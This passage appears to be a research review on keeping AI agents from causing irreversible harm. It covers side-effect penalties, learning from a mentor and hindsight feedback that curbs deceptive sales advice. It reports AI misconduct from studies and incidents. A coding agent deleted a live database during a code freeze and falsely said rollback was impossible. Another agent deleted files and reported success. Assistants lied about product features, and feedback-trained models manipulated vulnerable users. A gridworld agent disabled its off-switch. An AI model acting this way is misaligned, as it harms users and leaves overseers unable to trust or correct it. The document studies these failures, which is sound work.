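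*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even a lenient standard of optimality can be dangerous to pursue. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected discounted reward approaches the best possible from its current situation. If the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to such an agent. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means the agent either destroys itself or loses every opportunity to do so. For an agent in the real world, losing every such opportunity would mean losing much of its power to act.

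The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it gives up on a sequence of actions after a hundred attempts. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far, but in that environment the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore that possibility, so it has to try the sequence infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37%, and of surviving 10,000, less than one in 20,000.

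The theorem doesn't depend on a particular discount factor, so making the agent more patient wouldn't help. But it concerns unlimited time and a standard so demanding that nobody expects a deployed system to meet it. An agent can also decline to explore. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0.9 can take a safe action worth 1/2 per step or test another action that might start yielding 1 per step forever. Testing is worthwhile at first. After a failed test at step 100, the agent estimates the remaining chance of success at 1 in 103. Another test is then worth at most 0.46 on average, against 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops testing. It may miss a large reward, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding traps.

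### Learning by asking for help

An agent can learn about dangerous actions without trying them if it can ask someone who knows. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over control. Mentee is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, so nobody could build it exactly. The guarantee concerns discounted reward and its proof requires a bounded effective horizon, so an agent could satisfy the guarantee and still neglect a loss far beyond that horizon.

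Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a guarantee that doesn't rely on such broad Bayesian calculations. At each step t, their agent observes a situation x_t and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a high average payoff, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

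The agent never sees these payoffs. Instead it relies on an assumption called local generalisation, that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between situations x and x′, and L limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable as that distance grows.

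This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks about an ever smaller share of situations, its regret can approach 1, meaning that catastrophe is nearly certain even though the mentor would have avoided it. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and chooses which action is safe in each one independently, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. The agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are enough of them to make catastrophe almost inevitable.

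An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when catastrophes are not possible. The algorithm in the 2024 paper keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor, which keeps mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, it also asks for help whenever the current situation is unlike any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is about to take. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation.

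Over a million steps, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions with one feature, and a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions with ten. The algorithm may do much better than these upper limits, but the guarantee provides little assurance for a complicated task of realistic length.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment where actions have permanent effects. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can, under similar assumptions. Over time, the agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The state space can be infinite, which matters because a real-world agent never meets exactly the same state twice.

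These results all measure an agent's success against a mentor. If the mentor would drain the aquifer, an agent that learns to drain it has no regret by that measure. Plaut and colleagues say high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest avoiding the application if no such mentor exists. A doctor supervising an AI surgeon may well qualify, but it is harder to see who would for decisions about year 100, because nobody has lived through their consequences.

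Agents also need to learn to ask clarifying questions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports training small models partly on examples of what not to do. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper concludes that developers have to teach this with examples of good questions.

### Penalties for closing off options

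Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it makes things impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1)),

where d measures how far the actual state has departed from a baseline state s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. The simplest measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But that gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the rest.

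Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

S is the set of all states, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It equals the expected value of γ_r^N on the best route, where N is the number of steps the route takes and γ_r is a discount factor used only for this purpose. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there.

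Suppose the town has ten possible states, five with water and five without. It can reach all ten while the aquifer is intact, but only the five without water once the aquifer is drained. Without discounting, draining lowers the reachability of each of the other five states by 1, so d is 5/10 = 0.5. β must therefore be greater than 20 for the penalty to outweigh the gain of 10 units.

A lower discount factor γ_r makes this part of the objective more cautious, whereas a lower γ on the reward makes the agent neglect the loss of the water. If the aquifer would refill after 10,000 years, every state is still reachable at γ_r = 1, and draining the aquifer incurs no penalty. At γ_r = 0.99 per year, the states with water are practically out of reach, so the penalty is almost as large as for a permanent loss.

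Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocked the way to a goal. The quickest route pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out, while a slightly longer route left it where it could still be moved back. Agents with no penalty and agents with the simple reachability penalty took the quick route. Agents with relative reachability took the longer route and achieved nearly the best possible score.

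Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, looks at goals instead of states. The agent gets its main reward R and also a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it started by taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

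R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The fraction measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, as a share of what it could achieve by doing nothing. The idea is that an action which ruins many random goals will probably ruin the one the designer should have specified. In a gridworld where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, five random goals were enough to stop it from doing so.

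Turner and colleagues also built a gridworld in which the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. An agent with the full method left the switch alone, because the method penalises increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, and avoiding shutdown would have greatly increased that ability. The original version of relative reachability penalises only decreases, and the agent that used it disabled the switch.

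A version of attainable utility preservation that looked only one step ahead failed this test. An agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately was penalized by only 1 unit, instead of 250, for each goal that depends on staying on, at a discount factor of 0.996. The successful version compared what the agent could do after several further steps of inaction. Krakovna and colleagues note that this comparison still misses effects that appear after those steps. A penalty meant to prevent permanent harm can therefore also have a short horizon.

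### What the penalties get wrong

The choice of baseline matters because the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the penalty led the agent to take the dish away, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent.

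The best baseline in these tests was what would happen if the agent skipped only its latest action, but it can also fail. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, that baseline is a crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The agent also has no reason to stop a leak that is already draining the aquifer. Attainable utility preservation would even penalise stopping the leak, because that changes what is attainable.

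The size of the penalty, set by λ, is also hard to choose. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. When λ was too low, the agent caused side effects again. The researchers suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. The right λ also depends on the units of the main reward. If the town measured its gain in thousandths of a unit, the designer would have to multiply λ by a thousand to get the same behaviour.

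A penalty large enough to protect the aquifer may also prevent irreversible acts that people want. Eradicating a disease, for example, makes every state with the disease unreachable. If sealing a poisoned well closed off half the possible states, an agent with β just above 20 would refuse to seal it for 8 units, just as it would refuse to drain the aquifer for 10. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which a system could learn from human feedback. That would help with the well, but the weights would then depend on the same raters whose short horizons the penalty might have corrected.

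Later work makes the connection with option value clearer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a game in which the agent acts first and a person tells it the correct objective later. Until then, the agent maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. If one plausible objective values the aquifer at 16 and an equally likely one values it at 0, the agent waits, with an expected value of 13, as the town did. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) similarly rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Both methods depend on some idea of what people may want later, and a list based on today's tasks could easily omit what the residents of year 100 will need.

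### Work since 2025

It is still unclear how to apply these penalties outside small simulations. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states requires a million comparisons. Turner reports that attainable utility preservation works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns grow and die on a grid. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which is impossible in an open-ended setting.

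*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) identifies a different problem, in which an assistant can take over decisions from a bystander while leaving every state reachable, because the assistant can still bring those states about. Neither kind of penalty would detect this loss of control. For example, a town could keep its aquifer but lose all say in how it is used. The paper instead measures how much the bystander's own actions influence what happens next.

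*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the size of the penalty by adjusting λ while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, so developers no longer have to learn a value function for each auxiliary goal. But limiting the rate of violations still allows occasional ones, which is a problem if a single violation is enough to lose the aquifer.

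Other researchers now classify an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what a language model agent has in its context from what it has done to the world. Deleting text undoes a change to the context, but some effects on the world cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool come with a declaration of how reversible its effects are. Under this proposal, restoring a file does not count as undoing a leak, because the people who read the file still know what it contained. These labels require much less computation than measuring reachability, but someone has to write and check them.

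### Why preference data teach little about permanent harm

One obstacle to teaching a model caution through human ratings alone is that chances to cause permanent harm are rare. If they arise in one prompt out of 10,000, a set of 50,000 comparisons contains about five of them.

A more basic difficulty is that comparisons rank results without measuring how bad the worst one is. Suppose a coding agent can tidy a database carefully or quickly. The careful method leaves a slightly messy result, and the quick one usually leaves a neat result but sometimes destroys the data. Nine raters in ten prefer the neat result to the messy one, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it 2.2 higher. If 999 in 1,000 prefer the messy result to destroyed data, the model scores destroyed data 6.9 below the messy result. An agent that maximises its expected score will then use the quick method unless the chance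 of destroying the data exceeds

2.2 / (2.2 + 6.9) ≈ 24%.

Stronger agreement among the raters barely helps. Even if only one in a million preferred the destroyed data, the agent would accept an almost 14% risk of destroying it. It would refuse a 1% risk only if the messy result scored about 218 points above destroyed data, and no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish that gap from one of 20 points. The raters' choices show clearly which result they think is worse, but not how much risk they would accept.

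Raters can instead judge how the agent works, and mark it down for deleting things without checking. This avoids the calculation with outcome scores, but most careless runs end well. If the quick method destroys the data once in a hundred runs, raters who look at the results will see a neat database, finished in less time, in the other 99. Krakovna and colleagues also doubt that human feedback alone would teach an agent a general habit of avoiding side effects. They expect success to depend on how varied the rated situations are and how well the agent generalises from them.

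*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example of that generalisation going wrong after training. A user asked an agent to delete a file the user had added that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user said there was no need to check. The agent then saved a note that the user preferred action over confirmation "even for irreversible actions", although the user had approved only a small shortcut and had said nothing about irreversible actions.

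### Deployed agents and irreversible actions

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a chatbot's mistakes are usually recoverable because the user can notice them and discard the answer, while an agent with tools may change something before anyone looks. This understates the harm bad advice can do, since a town can drain its aquifer on a chatbot's recommendation. But an agent with tools does remove one chance for someone to stop the mistake.

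In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrote that a rollback was impossible. The harm was reversed only because Lemkin didn't believe this and tried a rollback anyway, which recovered the data.

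Discounting probably doesn't explain this deletion. The loss was immediate, so even an objective with a very steep discount would have given it nearly full weight. A missing safeguard is a simpler explanation. The agent had permission to alter the live database, and the freeze existed only as instructions in a conversation. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent's objective was. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Training may have made the agent too eager to act, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

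Newer agents have behaved similarly in tests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one of its cases, the instructions moved from archiving some files to deleting files on a much larger scale, a sign that the instructions might be mistaken. Without asking for confirmation, Gemini 3 Flash deleted the files, including the archive it had just made, and reported success.

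Some agents respond to whether an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one item. Under one set of conditions, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one made four of 13 agents go ahead more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points. That is sensible if it reflects caution about permanent actions, but caution can come too late. In one irreversible test, Qwen3.5-27B often went ahead with a cancellation, and in 63% of those runs it mentioned the other matching item in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

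Many tools leave such decisions to the agent. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that programmers publish through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. It estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 95%. About 70% also lack a label marking them as destructive. The application that runs the agent may still ask the user, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often deletions happen without a check. A language model did most of the classification, and two people who reviewed a sample thought it had called a few harmless or reversible tools destructive.

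Safeguards of this kind can work without any change to the model's objective. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence of a real fault or the user confirmed a second time reduced this over-correction by about 72% across two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. The agents still falsely admitted to mistakes fairly often, but they destroyed much less. A written rule that required evidence, with no technical barrier, reduced over-correction by about 69%, nearly as much as the gate in this setting.

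Gates work best for actions that a programmer can recognise in advance, such as deleting a table. They are less useful against harm that builds up through thousands of harmless-looking steps, like pumping a little more water each day. For some permanent harms, they also leave the decision to the wrong people. If the town's engineer tells an agent to open the pumps, the engineer is also the one who confirms the action, and the residents of year 100 have no say.

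## Training experiments with immediate feedback

Liang and colleagues at Princeton measured how much it matters that an assistant's answer can influence a rater's forecast. They trained the same assistants on two kinds of feedback, in which a simulated customer rated the assistant either right after the conversation or after learning how the purchase had turned out. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

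### Foresight value and hindsight value

The two kinds of feedback estimate the same thing in different ways. Let s be the true state of the world, such as which products have which features, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the total reward the customer can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. The two estimates are

V_foresight(z) = E[U(s, z)], where s follows the customer's beliefs, which depend on z, and

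V_hindsight(z) = E[U(s, z)], where s follows a separate model of the world.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and thinks there is a 30% chance that a cheap set has it. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, buying the set has a foresight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the assistant falsely claims that the set has 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the foresight value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The set still lacks 8K, so the hindsight value of buying it remains −1. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie, while training on hindsight punishes it if the customer buys the set.

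The conversation can still affect hindsight value by changing what the customer buys, but it can't change how good that purchase turns out to be. Liang and colleagues argue that the separate model doesn't have to be accurate. It isn't given the conversation, so its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, and the assistant has no incentive to try to influence them.

### The design, and a television without 8K

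The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. They gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer could choose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, and the data listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The assistant could see this information, but the customer had to ask for it.

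A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It talked to the chatbots of two competing businesses and picked the business whose service it preferred. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In some runs they fitted a reward model and optimised the assistant with PPO. In others they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the assistant to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

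With "partial hindsight", the customer learned only whether the option it had chosen met its requirement. With "oracle hindsight", it received the full information.

The researchers also scored each outcome by its true utility, which doesn't depend on the customer's opinion of the chatbot. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

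In one test conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest set that offered it. Option A had 8K and cost $1,860. Option B cost $1,010, but the data didn't specify its resolution. Option C had 8K and cost $1,438. Buying C therefore scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1.

The Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate feedback correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K. It then contradicted itself by recommending B as the most affordable set with 8K, and added that B could play 3D films, which was false according to the data. The customer bought B. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended C, and the customer bought it.

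We can see how the ratings could produce this difference by imagining that the two answers came from competing stores. Straight after the conversations, the customer compares what it believes are two 8K sets, one for $1,010 and one for $1,438, and prefers the first store. Once it learns that the cheaper set doesn't have 8K, it prefers the second, so the same two conversations go into the training data with the opposite label.

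In another example, none of the three televisions had 8K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. An honest answer lets the customer leave with a score of 0 instead of −1.

### Satisfaction and utility move apart

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell, eventually below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

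| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | partial hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Each unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no customer can score more than 1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that between 71% and 86% of customers bought something unsuitable. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they gave the assistant almost the highest possible rating.

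PPO with immediate feedback led to significantly lower utility than DPO. PPO generates new answers throughout training, which may give it more chances to find a lie that works, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on restaurants and courses, so the effect isn't limited to shopping. The weaker simulator in the table was the assistant's own model. Using it preserved most of the benefit, although it predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70B model.

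Partial hindsight covers only the chosen option, so it can't show that another would have been better. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B had them for $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A did. The customer bought A, which scores 770/950 = 0.81, and would never find out about B. The residents of the town with the aquifer have the same difficulty. They can see what happened after they drained it, but not what would have happened if they had kept the water.

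The researchers also ran general benchmarks on Llama-3-8B after training it only on shopping conversations. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains invented information. On its question-answering part, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, about the level of guessing, and was 58% after hindsight training. On another benchmark, TrustLLM, the average score for avoiding invented information went from 0.44 to 0.43 with immediate feedback and to 0.50 with hindsight. The model refused 62% of requests for private information before training, 58% after immediate feedback and 71% after hindsight training. Some of these changes are too small to mean much individually, but all three scores fell after immediate feedback and rose after hindsight training. Rewarding false claims in shopping conversations seems to make a model slightly less truthful about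 other things too.

### A trial with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with 200 people recruited online. Each received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. The chatbots' replies came from Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

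| Training feedback | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. For the assistant trained with hindsight, people's first ratings correlated with how well they had actually done, but there was no significant correlation for the other assistant.

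The participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, and the purchases were imaginary, so "regret" means choosing to return a product they had not paid for. The trial is better evidence that people believe the chatbot's false claims than of how much real customers would lose.

In a separate check of the simulated customer, 30 people judged each of 10 scenarios. The simulated customer agreed with the majority's preferred store in all 10. This is encouraging, but with only 10 scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be around 75%, and the majority preference doesn't show how much people disagreed.

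### What the comparison isolates

Both versions of the assistant started from the same model and were trained on the same task with the same algorithm. The difference was what the customer knew when it gave feedback. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short feedback horizon can cause an assistant to mislead people, at least in settings like this one.

The simulated customers wanted 8K both when they bought the television and when they got it home, so the harm came from a bad forecast rather than a preference for early benefits. Only one purchase separated the advice from its consequence. The buyer bore the loss and could often undo it by returning the product, and nobody in the future was affected. The study therefore supports the claim that raters can reward advice whose bad effects they haven't seen yet, which is one step in the argument about long-term harm. It doesn't measure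 what happens when those effects take decades or can't be reversed.

The setting probably also exaggerates the effect. The chatbot was the customer's only source of information about the hidden features, whereas a real shopper can look up the specifications, read reviews or avoid a store that has misled them before.

### Vulnerable users

In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training could push a model to please its users. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated sixteenth and fewer like the worst-rated sixteenth. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in most cases.

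Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who wanted an excuse to drink, steal or gamble. It learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and to agree with their political opinions, however extreme. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it left out the risks, and more of them went ahead. In that setting, simulated users who went ahead always had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit this is unrealistic.

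At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, but most real people seeking help wouldn't. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity; a test that averages over ordinary users can easily miss harm aimed at 2% of users.

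The researchers tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, this filtering led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter missed this behaviour more often because it looked like ordinary advice.

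These experiments vary which users give bad feedback, but not when they give it. Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness, a taste for flattery, ignorance of what the chatbot has done, and deliberate sabotage among the reasons for bad feedback. Collecting ratings later would help with some of these more than others. A traveller who rates the assistant at the airport will know that the booking was false. But a user who wants an excuse to drink today may still want one next month and give the same rating.

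### Later experiments

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users had short-sighted preferences, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the other users.

In the therapy setting, larger models were much less likely to exploit these users, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two settings, larger models were more harmful, with correlations of +0.81 for general advice and +0.72 for political questions.

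To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also described users' vulnerabilities explicitly and removed the differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem better at responding to a clear warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at noticing that someone wants approval and exploiting it.

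Safety training explains much of the models' resistance to becoming exploitative in the therapy setting. Two 7B models without this training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Still, it was hard to predict which models would resist. The 4B, 7B and 14B Qwen models all treated both groups of users equally at the start, but the 4B model ended up more exploitative than the two smaller Qwen models.

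The training algorithm may matter too. Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour even in a model with 27 billion parameters. Their method picked the 10 best-rated of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if a user liked it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, which mainly reinforces answers the model already gives fairly often. If a safety-trained model almost never encourages a smoker, this method will rarely have such an answer to reinforce.

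In both advice settings, asking the user a question tended to raise the simulated rating, so a model could please short-sighted users without encouraging them to harm themselves. Three human annotators agreed with the automatic measure of harm nearly as well as with each other. The simulated ratings are less well supported, because a second language model's ratings often differed from them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is closer to the Princeton experiment. It uses shopping conversations, among other tests, to study statements models make without regard for whether they are true, and finds that RLHF makes the problem significantly worse. One form it examines is paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Paltering would be harder to catch than a false claim about 8K, even with hindsight, because the customer might blame their own misunderstanding.

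*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines a related pressure, models competing for an audience. *Position* (2026) argues that comparing responses within a single session overvalues agreement and reassurance. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Eshuijs and colleagues varied how much users knew about the consequences, so the causal evidence on that point still comes mainly from the Princeton study.

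### Could a simulator look decades ahead?

In the shopping task, the product data already contained the answer the simulator needed, but a simulator for the aquifer would have to forecast its answer.

Some distant harms are easier to forecast than this suggests. To justify a warning against draining, a simulator only has to predict that the water won't come back, which hydrologists can estimate from the rock and the rainfall. It doesn't have to predict who will live in the town or what they will grow. Forecasting is much harder when the harm depends on how people respond, as it would if an assistant gradually changed how a generation makes friends.

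The forecasts are hard to check in either case. A developer could ask a language model to predict the results of decisions made in 1950, but the model's training data probably describes what happened next. The developer could also test predictions over a few months, but a simulator that does well over months may still do badly over decades.

The weaker simulator's success in the shopping task is only partly reassuring. It shows that hindsight feedback can work even when the simulator makes some errors about televisions. But if the same model serves as both assistant and simulator, and it wrongly predicts that aquifers refill within a few years, the assistant will recommend draining them and the simulator will predict a good outcome. Hiding the conversation from the simulator prevents the assistant from misleading it, but doesn't correct an error they share.

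*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) moves towards longer horizons with a proof of concept in which a language model simulates how events in society might unfold if people followed a piece of advice. Developers then use the result to improve the advice or retrain the model. The paper reports substantially better alignment, but this doesn't establish that the forecasts were right, because making a model consider indirect harm could improve its advice even if the predicted events never happened.

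Simulated people can also give up mistaken beliefs too easily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models meant to act like students with a particular misconception. After receiving feedback, the models tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again, even if the feedback was about a different mistake. A simulated resident who is supposed to be misinformed about the aquifer might likewise become well informed at the first hint, making the town's future look better than it would be.

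Even a perfect simulator has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. The error shrinks as N grows, but the bound measures it against a discounted total. Suppose rewards after the simulation stops can differ by at most 1 unit a year. At γ = 0.95 a year, 13 years of hindsight keep the error below the 10 units that the town gains by draining. That is enough to identify the better choice by the discounted standard, which is to drain, although the losses don't begin for another 87 years. At γ = 0.99 the better choice is to preserve the aquifer, but the simulation would have to run until about year 131 before an evaluator saw the losses outweigh the gain.

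Rare disasters are also a problem here, as they are when raters judge a coding agent by its results. If risky advice turns out slightly better than safe advice in 99 of 100 simulated futures and causes a permanent catastrophe in the other, an evaluator who sees one future for each answer will nearly always prefer the risky advice. An evaluator who saw no outcomes but knew about the 1% risk might well have chosen the safe advice. For such harms, hindsight could make training worse unless the evaluator sees many possible futures at once, including the catastrophic one, and the simulator gives that future roughly the right probability.

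## Trials with users and records from deployed systems

Simulated users gave most of the feedback in the training experiments, and a simulation can't measure how much a flattering assistant harms the people who enjoy it. Randomised trials with real users can measure some of that harm. Researchers randomly assign people to different assistants, so any difference between the groups comes from the assistants or from luck. Records of ordinary use cover far more people, but those people chose what to ask and how to respond.

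### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models side with their users. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which the community had voted that the poster behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature.

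The researchers' summary is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it is close to the average of the three results and a ratio would be undefined for the Reddit posts, where people's rate was zero.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma based on one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a sycophantic or a critical assistant. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on a 7-point scale.

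| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, sycophancy made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the assistant's answers as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

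Warning labels may not help much. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement roughly as much as when they believed a person had written it. Many also described the sycophantic assistant as fair or objective.

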